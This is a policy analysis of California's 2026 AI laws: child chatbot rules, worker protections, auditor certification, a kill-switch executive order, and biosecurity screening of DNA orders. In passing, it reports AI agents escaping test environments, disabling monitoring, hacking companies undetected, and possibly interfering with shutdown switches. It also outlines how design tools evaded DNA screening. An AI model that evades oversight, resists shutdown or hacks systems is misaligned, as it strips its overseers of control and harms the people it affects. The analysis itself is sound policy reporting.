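The most important change is in the main rule. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of the listed harms. Under SB 1119, a company can offer minors such a chatbot if it takes reasonable measures against those harms. One bad answer does not by itself show that the company broke the law.

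The new wording also resolves some of the industry's complaints about vagueness. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), opponents of that bill argued that nobody could say what counts as encouraging disordered eating, since advice that helps one child might harm another, but SB 1119 defines disordered eating by widely adopted clinical standards. Opponents also gave the example of a kind answer about Santa Claus, which few people would regard as flattery out of proportion to the context.

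The law sets a lower standard but covers more kinds of behavior, including five that AB 1064 did not name directly. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, pressing the child to spend money to keep the relationship going, or helping the child hide the conversations from a parent.

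A company could have avoided AB 1064 by offering children a chatbot without memory. SB 1119 makes that version the default, so a chatbot may not build a lasting memory of a child unless a parent turns the feature on, though the law gives companies some leeway with users aged 16 and 17.

Under SB 1119, a company can still exclude minors altogether, but it must then publish how it checks ages. The bill therefore does not guarantee teenagers access to chatbots, which Newsom had said they needed to learn to use safely. But it gives companies a practical way to serve teenagers, which answers his fear that the law itself would amount to a total ban.

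### Crisis protocols, audits and lawsuits

Raine's family alleged that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family. SB 1119 addresses both allegations by requiring a company to try to prevent its chatbot from discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Because the company can choose the crisis line, a parent may not hear about a threat in time. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

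Before releasing a chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children, explain its testing methods and reduce the risks it finds. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later. The auditor writes a full report, the attorney general receives a summary, and the company publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause.

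Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032, according to the bill's text at CalMatters (2026). This exemption is hard to reconcile with Newsom's objection to SB 1047's focus on large models. A small company can make a very popular companion chatbot, and the harm to a child doesn't depend on the company's revenue. The exemption may well cover Character Technologies, the company that Sewell Setzer's family sued. The law's other duties apply to small companies, so the gap is smaller than in SB 53, but Newsom again accepted a threshold that exempts small developers from the most expensive requirement.

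The bill's right to sue was unusual, though SB 243 already had one. WilmerHale found no similar right in the other AI and privacy bills it reviewed that year, which left enforcement to state officials. Legislators had also weakened this part of the bill. They removed language from earlier drafts that expressly allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors. They also dropped an early draft's requirement that the attorney general publish a yearly report on the audits.

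SB 1119 works much as SB 1047 would have. A company must assess a product before release, put safeguards in place and hire an outsider to check them. Newsom evidently accepted that approach when the product was a chatbot for children and the harms were already the subject of lawsuits.

### How much opposition SB 1119 faced

The industry opposed SB 1119 less strongly than it had opposed AB 1064. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Child-safety and technology groups criticized the measure and argued that the legislature should handle the issue, and the sponsors paused their campaign. SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on the measure's framework, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

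In April, a business coalition opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". In its letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the coalition also welcomed that the subject had moved from ballot proposals back to the legislature. Companies may have preferred a bill they could negotiate to a ballot measure they would have had to defeat.

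The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1119 by 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The Senate had passed AB 1064 by 31 to 6. Signing SB 1119 therefore took less political courage than signing AB 1064 would have, and it is only moderate evidence that Newsom would defy the AI industry over a high-risk use.

SB 1119 was one of 13 child-safety bills Newsom signed that day. Others bar large social media platforms from offering addictive feeds and autoplay to users under 16, even with a parent's consent, and let courts award up to $1 million per child in statutory damages against careless platforms with over $100 million in revenue, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

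### Layoffs and workplace surveillance

California already required larger employers to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff, relocation or closure. SB 951 requires that notice to include information about AI if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses by replacing or automating the work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law also directs the state's Employment Development Department to study how AI affects hiring and the workforce.

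SB 951 does not stop or delay any layoff. Its value depends on employers' honesty, because they are the ones who know why they cut the jobs. A company that fears bad publicity might blame weak sales, while one that wants to impress investors might exaggerate the role of AI. Still, the law fits Newsom's demand for evidence better than most of the bills he signed, because the state would learn something about where AI is replacing people even from imperfect notices.

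AB 1883 restricts surveillance tools that use AI to infer workers' emotions or that collect data from their nervous systems. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported her experience without linking it to a particular bill, but AB 1883 seems aimed at such tools. Whether it covers the software Pillion uses may depend on whether scoring how caring she sounds counts as inferring what she feels.

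AB 1331 generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The law is easy to defend, and it probably affects few employers because California already barred them from making audio or video recordings there.

Newsom signed three other union-supported laws earlier in September that limit the replacement of people by AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes them as follows:

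- SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI.
- AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people.
- AB 1609 requires businesses to connect customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request.

These laws are a bigger departure from his earlier record than SB 947. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1220, which would have stopped public agencies from using AI to eliminate call center jobs, saying a prohibition "would be premature". Two years later he signed prohibitions for universities and schools. His administration may have finished the studies it was waiting for by then, or he may have thought teaching was different from answering calls about benefits. Better drafting does not explain the change, because the bills were not redrafted versions of SB 1220.

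### Clinical tools and two vetoes

In 2024, Newsom signed SB 1120, which stops insurers from letting software decide whether a patient needs treatment. AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, similarly requires licensed health professionals, not AI, to make the decisions in clinical practice. A nurse should therefore be able to act on her own judgment when she disagrees with hospital software that predicts which patients are deteriorating.

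SB 503 requires companies that make health care AI tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A tool might, for example, underestimate how ill some patients are because its training data included few people like them. SB 503 is one of the few laws Newsom signed that place a duty on developers for a high-risk use of AI, so it is closer than most to what his SB 1047 veto letter seemed to call for.

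On the same day, he vetoed two AI bills that unions had wanted as protection for health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed the laws he signed but told Johnson there was still work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare". Pillion was unhappy about the vetoes but called the overall outcome "a big win for us". Sandy Reding, who leads the nurses' association, said the signings made it "a historic day in California".

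Health care is as clearly high-risk as any setting, so the two vetoes cast some doubt on the idea that Newsom had fully accepted use-based rules. They also show that he could veto a bill with strong union support during the same push. The vetoes would be weaker evidence of his view of regulation if he had objected only to drafting or cost.

### Better drafting

The shift from 2025 could be due to better bills, growing concern about AI, or union pressure before Newsom's expected run for president. Some evidence supports each explanation, and all three could be true.

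There is a strong case that Newsom signed SB 1119 because it was better drafted than AB 1064. He said in 2025 what was wrong with AB 1064, legislators changed it, and he signed the result well before the deadline. The case is also fairly strong for SB 947, because legislators removed both provisions whose wording he had criticized. SB 947 is also weaker than SB 7 in most respects, and Newsom would have had less reason to insist on a weaker bill if he had merely given in to the unions. However, the legislature may have weakened it for its own reasons.

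The way the bills were written does not explain why Newsom stopped waiting for evidence about the privacy agency's rules, or why he accepted limits on replacing teachers with AI after calling a similar idea premature.

### Worsening harms and public opinion

Newsom had shown more concern about jobs during the year. In May 2026 he signed an executive order to prepare workers and businesses for disruption by AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions said polls showed strong support for its bills across the political spectrum, but it had an interest in saying so and its announcement gave no figures.

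Public concern about chatbots cannot be the main reason Newsom preferred SB 1119 to the stricter AB 1064, because the dangers were already well known when he vetoed AB 1064. The Raine and Setzer families had sued by then, and a survey cited by the bill's supporters had found by May 2025 that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions. Public concern may still have helped SB 1119 pass the Senate without a no vote.

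### Union pressure and the presidential race

On 4 February 2026, labor leaders from several states went to Sacramento and told Newsom to regulate AI at work if he wanted their support for president. CalMatters reported that the group included Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, and the heads of five state federations. Some of the leaders came from states that vote early in the Democratic primaries or hoped to. According to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026), they also pointed to his close relationships with Silicon Valley.

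Newsom had not declared a run for president, but in September he visited South Carolina, which votes first in the 2028 Democratic primary. He then signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list. The national AFL-CIO praised the new laws, though its spokesman told Johnson it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

Newsom signed seven of the nine union-backed bills, but that count alone does not show that he gave unions special treatment, because he signs most bills. At his 2025 veto rate of 13.4%, he would have vetoed about one of the nine, and he vetoed two. The comparison slightly understates the unions' success, since many bills that reach a governor are uncontroversial and business groups fought some of these hard. The change from 2025, when he vetoed several union-backed AI bills, including SB 7, is better evidence of special treatment.

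Newsom was also willing to disappoint unions that month. *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* (Walters, 2026) describes his vetoes of bills on pensions, working from home and the environment, which pleased the right but angered some unions and advocacy groups. If he was courting labor for 2028, he did so selectively. Helping unions on AI may have been cheap, since those bills cost the state little compared with higher pensions.

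A presidential campaign also gave him reason to avoid harming the industry. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students in February that she would not want to be "the governor who caused a recession" if she might seek federal office. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had set up political committees to support AI-friendly candidates, according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*. Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, replied to the unions that he had already given California the country's most comprehensive and pro-worker approach to AI.

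By September, national politics seemed to favor regulation. President Trump had just hosted AI executives who endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation. The next day, Newsom signed the worker bills in response. He also signed an executive order that California would keep calling the technology "artificial intelligence", as a joke about the White House's new name for it, "Super Intelligence". Whether or not any union had asked for the bills, they let him contrast himself with Trump.

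On balance, better drafting is enough to explain Newsom's decision on SB 1119. It also explains most of his decision on SB 947, but union pressure is the most likely reason he dropped his request to wait for evidence. Union pressure probably also helped the bills on replacing teachers. Its effect is hard to separate from that of public opinion, because a union's threat to withhold support matters more when voters care about the issue.

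### The tally for 2026

Newsom signed hundreds of bills in his final year, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). The table lists this section's AI bills, assessed by the same three criteria from his SB 1047 letter.

| Bill | Subject | Deployment criterion met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Discipline and firing by software | Critical decisions | Signed |
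| SB 951 | Layoffs caused by AI | None | Signed |
| AB 1883 | Emotion and nervous-system surveillance | Sensitive data | Signed |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Sensitive data, arguably | Signed |
| AB 1979 | Clinical decisions | High-risk environment, critical decisions | Signed |
| SB 503 | Bias in clinical tools | High-risk environment, critical decisions | Signed |
| SB 928 | Replacement of university faculty | None | Signed |
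| AB 2148 | Replacement of school staff | None | Signed |
| AB 1609 | Human customer service | None | Signed |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbots for children | High-risk environment, arguably | Signed |
| Two union-backed bills | Protection of health care workers | High-risk environment | Vetoed |

Newsom vetoed two of these 12 bills, or 17%, compared with 27% of the AI bills in 2025 and 22% in 2024. Including laws on outside auditors, gene synthesis, AI labels, lawyers' use of AI and digital impersonation brings the number signed to about 20 and lowers the veto rate to about 9%. The true rate is probably higher, because the governor's office publicizes the bills he signs more than the ones he vetoes.

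Six of the eight bills in the table that met one of his criteria (75%) became law. In 2024 and 2025, he signed eight of 14 (57%). We would expect an increase from his SB 1047 letter, but this one is too small to mean much by itself, because one more veto would have removed most of it.

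## Auditors, shutdown powers and the November 2026 report

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut down their models. SB 53 kept only a weaker version of the reporting requirement. In the last months of his term, Newsom returned to all three ideas. In September 2026 he signed two laws on AI auditors and ordered a study of kill switches, and in November his administration recommended that the state itself be able to shut down a dangerous model. As of early December, the November recommendations had not become law, and California did not require any developer to hire an auditor for its frontier models or build a kill switch.

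### The two laws on auditors

SB 813, by Senator McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The Government Operations Agency sets the criteria and handles applications. According to CalMatters' summary, a June 2026 version of the bill gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these organizations.

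AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), these auditors check whether AI systems comply with state law, whereas SB 813's verification organizations assess safety. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, so an auditor might find that a company follows its framework while a verification organization finds the framework too weak.

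Neither law requires companies to use these outsiders, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out. Both laws regulate the people who do the checking, and any duty to have an audit has to come from another law. SB 1119 imposes that duty for chatbots that children use, but SB 53 does not impose it for frontier models.

SB 53 has no audit requirement because legislators dropped the audits planned for 2030 "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For the same reason, they raised the revenue a company needs to count as a large frontier developer.

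There is a practical case for starting with a voluntary system, because the state had not certified any verification organizations when Newsom signed SB 813, so companies could not have hired one right away. People who commented on the 2025 expert report had also warned that AI auditing had few standards. But the lack of auditors is a better reason to delay a requirement than to have none, and a law can set a later start date, as the summer draft of SB 53 did and as SB 1119 does.

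Some companies may hire outside assessors anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that they would commit to third-party monitoring, and a state certificate could help them show that their assessors are competent. But when assessment is voluntary, the company with the most to hide is the most likely to refuse it.

### What Executive Order N-9-26 ordered

On 18 September, about a week after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* cites recent events as the reason, including apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons. It also cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. These events had led many Americans, including some heads of AI companies, to call for slower development and stricter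 rules.

The order set three deadlines for the Government Operations Agency:

- By 16 November 2026, it had to send Newsom recommendations for changing state law on AI safety.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations.
- By 1 December 2027, it must finish a first set of tasks under another section of the state code, apparently the one that AB 1405 created, and begin a second set.

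The May deadline is eight months earlier than the one in the June version of SB 813.

For the recommendations, the agency had to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom asked for advice on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of at least four changes to the law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have a verification organization on site in their laboratories, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
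- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with a verification organization checking regularly that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

The order did not put any of these proposals into effect. A governor can direct state agencies, but new duties for private companies generally need a statute. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not require a shutoff yet, although Newsom's office announced it as one to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". The announcement also describes one proposal as having third parties write companies' safety plans, but in the order itself,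 companies would still write the plans and outsiders would verify them.

The first three measures depend on verification organizations, which is probably why Newsom sped up SB 813 in the same order. The fourth addresses the gap in SB 53's reporting rules that the Hugging Face attack exposed in July.

### The November report

Newsom named four outside experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies the regulation of AI at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who was disappointed in 2024 that SB 1047 left out threats to civil rights; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They had 54 days before the agency's deadline, compared with the nine months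 the 2025 working group had taken.

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington. Its central recommendation is that the state, not companies, should set baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent bodies would test models and verify compliance during training, development and deployment.

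A state minimum would remove SB 53's incentive to write a vague framework, because a company with poor safeguards could break the law even if it kept all its promises. SB 1047 fell between these two approaches because it let developers write their own protocols but required them to take reasonable care.

The report also recommends wider incident reporting and a two-part system for emergencies. A company would need a containment protocol, checked by outsiders, for shutting down its own models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown if necessary. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) says the state's power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

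The last major recommendation is a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

### Whom the recommendations would cover

Newsom's office advertised "baseline standards for all AI developers", but "all" probably means that every company in the regulated class would have to meet the same minimum standard, not that a two-person startup would. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions, includes a statement from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI. AVERI supported counting a company as a large frontier developer if it invests enough in AI research and development, whatever its revenue. Such a test would matter little if the main duties applied to every developer.

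AVERI did not specify how much investment would be enough, but the idea would fix a flaw in SB 53. The law's main duties do not apply to a laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and spends most of it on training frontier models but has nothing to sell yet. If heavy investment were enough to qualify, that laboratory would have the same duties as OpenAI. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also welcomed the report's proposal to fix the scope of existing laws.

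The new test is hard to reconcile with Newsom's objection to regulating models by their cost and computation. Research spending also measures cost, though for the whole company instead of a single training run. The test would cover wealthy developers without revenue, but not the maker of a small, cheap biology model. If the standards actually applied to every AI company, they would resolve the objection about size but burden the startups and academics Newsom had wanted to protect.

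As in SB 53, the duties would not depend on whether people use a model in hospitals, hiring or other sensitive settings.

### How the proposals compare with SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Order N-9-26: measures to study | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | Verification organization on site, with periodic audits | Mandatory testing and verification at every stage |
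| Safety standard | Company's own protocol, plus reasonable care | Company's framework, independently verified | State minimum, independently verified |
| Company's shutdown ability | Required for copies it controls | Kill switch, regularly verified | Verified containment protocol |
| State's shutdown power | None directly, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction | Not mentioned | Immediate shutdown order in an emergency |
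| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some cases of a model acting on its own | Add loss-of-control incidents | Expanded reporting |
| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | Not mentioned | Power to impose a cap |
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Large frontier developers, for on-site audits | Probably large frontier developers, including some with little revenue |

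In most rows, the November report goes further than the bill Newsom vetoed. The change in auditing may matter most. A yearly auditor mainly learns what a company did months earlier, from the company's own records. Evaluators in the laboratory could watch tests as they happen, which is useful when the danger comes from an unreleased model, but they could also grow too close to the staff they work beside.

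The report leaves open who would choose and pay the verification organizations, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group. This gap is important because if developers choose their own assessors, those with a reputation for leniency may attract more customers. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. SB 1047 had the same weakness, because each developer would have hired its own auditor. The state could reduce the conflict by assigning assessors or by paying them from a common fee charged to developers.

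The shutdown proposal is also stronger than SB 1047's shutdown requirement. A model that can disable monitoring might also interfere with a shutdown switch, so a switch that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's. Regular checks would help with that, but not with a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Unless a new law exempted those copies, as SB 1047 did, it would revive the 2024 dispute over open-source models.

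A state order to shut down a model could itself cause harm, because hospitals, banks and government offices may depend on the model. Officials would also have to act quickly on information that comes mostly from the company. Bullock had expected this part of the report to be "kind of silly" but found its advice on emergency powers very useful.

### The power to limit AI research by AI

AI systems already help write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. Some fear that they will take over so much of this work that each generation arrives faster than the last and people no longer understand how it was made. Newsom's office warned of a loss of "human visibility into and control of AI technology development".

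Under the report's proposal, the state would have the power to impose a cap but would use it only once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. *Newsom*, on the website of AI Special Session, a campaign for faster legislation, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Bullock's description of the report as banning recursive self-improvement is therefore too strong.

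The campaign wants legislators to impose a cap now, arguing that AI advances faster than government can act, so by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late. The objection is serious because a power held in reserve is useful only if officials notice the danger in time. AVERI's answer is monitoring, and it agreed with the report that verification organizations should make tracking steps toward recursive self-improvement their first priority.

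But an immediate cap would require the state to decide what to measure and where to set the limit. The state would also have to define recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a company might escape the cap by having one engineer approve each step. A broader definition could cover ordinary programming tools.

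### Reactions from safety groups, the industry and Becerra

Safety groups were enthusiastic. Jay Shooster, who leads Citizen Safe AI, said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law. Andrew Freedman called the report a "detailed roadmap" but expected disputes over logistics, timing, cost and the powers of the states and the federal government. Bullock thought the section on incident reporting was close to what he would have recommended, though he said much would depend on a bill's exact wording. All these reactions come from the governor's own collection, which favored praise.

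Nelson, a member of the panel, accused large technology companies of a "cavalier attitude toward risk", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Reich, another member, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models.

The leading developers have been clearer about outside monitoring than about the rest of the plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for third-party monitoring and a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed his call. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic had supported it only cautiously. Agreeing to an outside monitor is a much smaller concession than accepting minimum standards written by the state or an order to shut down a product, and the developers' September statements do not show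 that they would accept either of those.

Xavier Becerra, whom Californians elected in November to succeed Newsom, called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and promised to move quickly with the legislature on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He did not mention the power to limit recursive self-improvement, though he may have meant to include it when he said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

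Newsom also hopes the plan will influence Washington. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he called it a "template for how we should be doing it federally". Rubio-Licht thought it would be difficult to persuade enough of Congress, partly because of the industry's lobbying.

### Will there be a special session?

A governor can call the legislature into a special session on a particular subject. Laws from a special session can take effect sooner than ordinary ones, which usually start the following January. Newsom raised the possibility in September, and the 16 November deadline would have left time for a session before his term ended in January. After the report came out, AVERI urged him to call one or use his existing powers.

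Newsom did not commit to calling a special session. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he told the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He meant legislative leaders, who had not publicly agreed to a session. His caution was reasonable, because a governor can summon legislators but can't make them pass anything.

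On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Two senators had announced related proposals, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). McNerney's proposal would set safety standards and require evaluations, and Josh Becker's concerns the pace of AI development. Newsom also said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months.

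The new legislature takes office on 7 December, and Newsom has only a few weeks left in office. Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call any special session. Even without one, the legislature could take up the bills in its regular session, as Becerra's promise to act in January seems to require.

### What Newsom has said about the veto

Newsom does not appear to have said publicly whether he still thinks he was right to veto SB 1047. His executive order recounts his record on AI since 2023, including the experts he convened in 2024 and his signing of SB 53, but it does not mention SB 1047 or the veto. Neither do his published statements on the order and the November report.

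The order suggests how Newsom might defend himself. It describes the 2025 expert report as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models' capabilities and risks, which recalls the objection about evidence in his veto message. He could say that he asked for evidence, received it, signed a first law based on it, and is now responding to further evidence.

Lost Coast Outpost, in a CalMatters story, instead called the September order a "change of tune" on measures Newsom had rejected. That is fair for audits and kill switches but less fair for his general view, since he wrote in 2024 that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

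### New evidence or the cost of waiting

Newsom cites strong evidence on loss of control but weaker evidence on biological weapons. His office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On biological weapons, the order refers only to "apparent attempts", without giving a number or a source, and an attempt does not show that the AI gave useful help.

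Newsom's defenders can argue that this is how evidence-based policy should work. In 2024, the case for SB 1047 rested mostly on forecasts and on laboratory tests of what models might be able to do. By 2026, the state had evidence of actual failures at leading companies. That evidence also improved the proposals. Evaluators inside laboratories make more sense now that models have escaped during testing, as do regular checks on a kill switch now that agents have disabled monitoring. A law passed in 2024 might have required only a yearly audit and a kill switch that nobody had to test.

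The opposing argument is that Newsom waited for the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent. SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026, about six months before the Hugging Face attack. An outside auditor might have found weak testing environments, or agents that had been hacking other companies undetected for months. The bill's reporting rules would also have required companies to give the state some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that "waiting until after the damage is done is a losing strategy". Bommasani and colleagues had warned in 2025 that inaction could lead to severe harm if the most serious forecasts proved right.

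Neither case shows what would have happened under SB 1047. An auditor could have missed the same problems the companies did, and the bill might have covered few of the models involved. None of the incidents Newsom cites reached the scale of SB 1047's "critical harm", so waiting has so far done much less harm than the bill's supporters feared. That is partly luck, because nobody planned for the agents to stop where they did.

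The defense is strongest for the new proposals. In 2024 there was little basis for giving the state power to cap AI research by AI, and requiring auditors to work inside laboratories would have been premature because so few auditors existed. The defense is much weaker for the revived ideas. Even without having seen a rogue agent, a company could know that it should be able to turn off its own model, and the state could ask for a report when a model acts on its own. The objections to those duties in 2024 were mostly about cost and open-source software, not missing evidence.

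The timing of Newsom's change is also awkward for him. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, nearly six weeks before the legislature finished its work for the year, so he could have asked legislators to make outside audits mandatory while SB 813 was still before them. He may have tried privately, but the bill he signed in September left outside audits voluntary, and about a week later he ordered a study of whether to require them.

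Newsom had some reason to sign SB 813 as it was, since a mandatory system needs certified organizations and a veto would have delayed their certification. But the same reasoning applied to SB 1047. If he had signed that bill, its audits would already have begun. Instead, the agency has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for organizations that want to do the work.

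## Whether training size tracks danger: the evidence since the veto

Newsom's size objection relied on a forecast that smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. A compute threshold could miss a dangerous small model built for one job, such as designing proteins. It could also miss a general-purpose model that becomes dangerous with less training than lawmakers expected. The evidence since 2024 is mixed on specialized models and much stronger on general-purpose ones.

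### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from genes or proteins and can propose new ones. Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025). By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12 operations, or about 2.2 × 10^24, which is roughly a forty-fifth of the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53.

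A lower threshold would probably not bring Evo 2 under SB 53. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes DNA arguably meets none of these criteria.

King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment shows that a model with a small fraction of a frontier model's training can write a working genome. It doesn't show that a model could design a human pathogen, because these viruses can't infect people and the team worked from a well-studied natural virus.

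Evo 2's developers tried to limit misuse by leaving viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. This safeguard was easy to weaken. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, and the model got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also identify coronavirus variants that escape the immune system, but only slightly better than chance (0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

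Most biological models have no safeguards to weaken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, cites two surveys. One found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools. The other rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. These ratings reflect expert judgment about what a tool could do, and nobody has tested whether the tools would help an attacker.

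This evidence shows that small models with serious potential for misuse exist and that anyone can download many of them, which is a weaker claim than Newsom's. None of these studies compares the danger of small models with that of the largest general models. A design tool is mostly useful to someone who already knows how to run a laboratory, while a general chatbot can explain laboratory work to someone who doesn't. The risks may also combine, since a capable general model can operate a design tool for its user. Rules for the general model would then help with the small one too.

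### Screening DNA orders under AB 1864

Turning a design into a living organism requires physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from companies that make it to specification. AB 1864, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, adds a check at the ordering stage. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026).

Companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA in California, or sell it to customers there, must follow a federal screening framework from September 2024 and say so on a public website. The same rules apply to manufacturers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per day of violation, up from $1,000 in the May version.

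Under the framework, screening works roughly as follows, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026):

1. The company compares each order with known "sequences of concern", such as parts of dangerous pathogens.
2. If an order matches, the company checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Buyers of benchtop machines face the same check.
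3. The company reports orders that may be illegitimate, and keeps records.

The framework at first covered sequences of at least 200 letters. On 13 October 2026 the minimum fell to 50, and suppliers should now also look for shorter pieces that a customer could join together, even across several orders.

AB 1864 applies regardless of which model designed the sequence, or whether any model did. It is therefore better suited than any compute threshold to the case Newsom described. It also avoids the problem that came up in 2024 with regulating small models, because it places no obligations on university researchers who build biology models.

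However, AI can make the screening itself harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used open-source design software to write more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. Screening software could not reliably detect these versions because it looks for resemblance to known sequences. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked.

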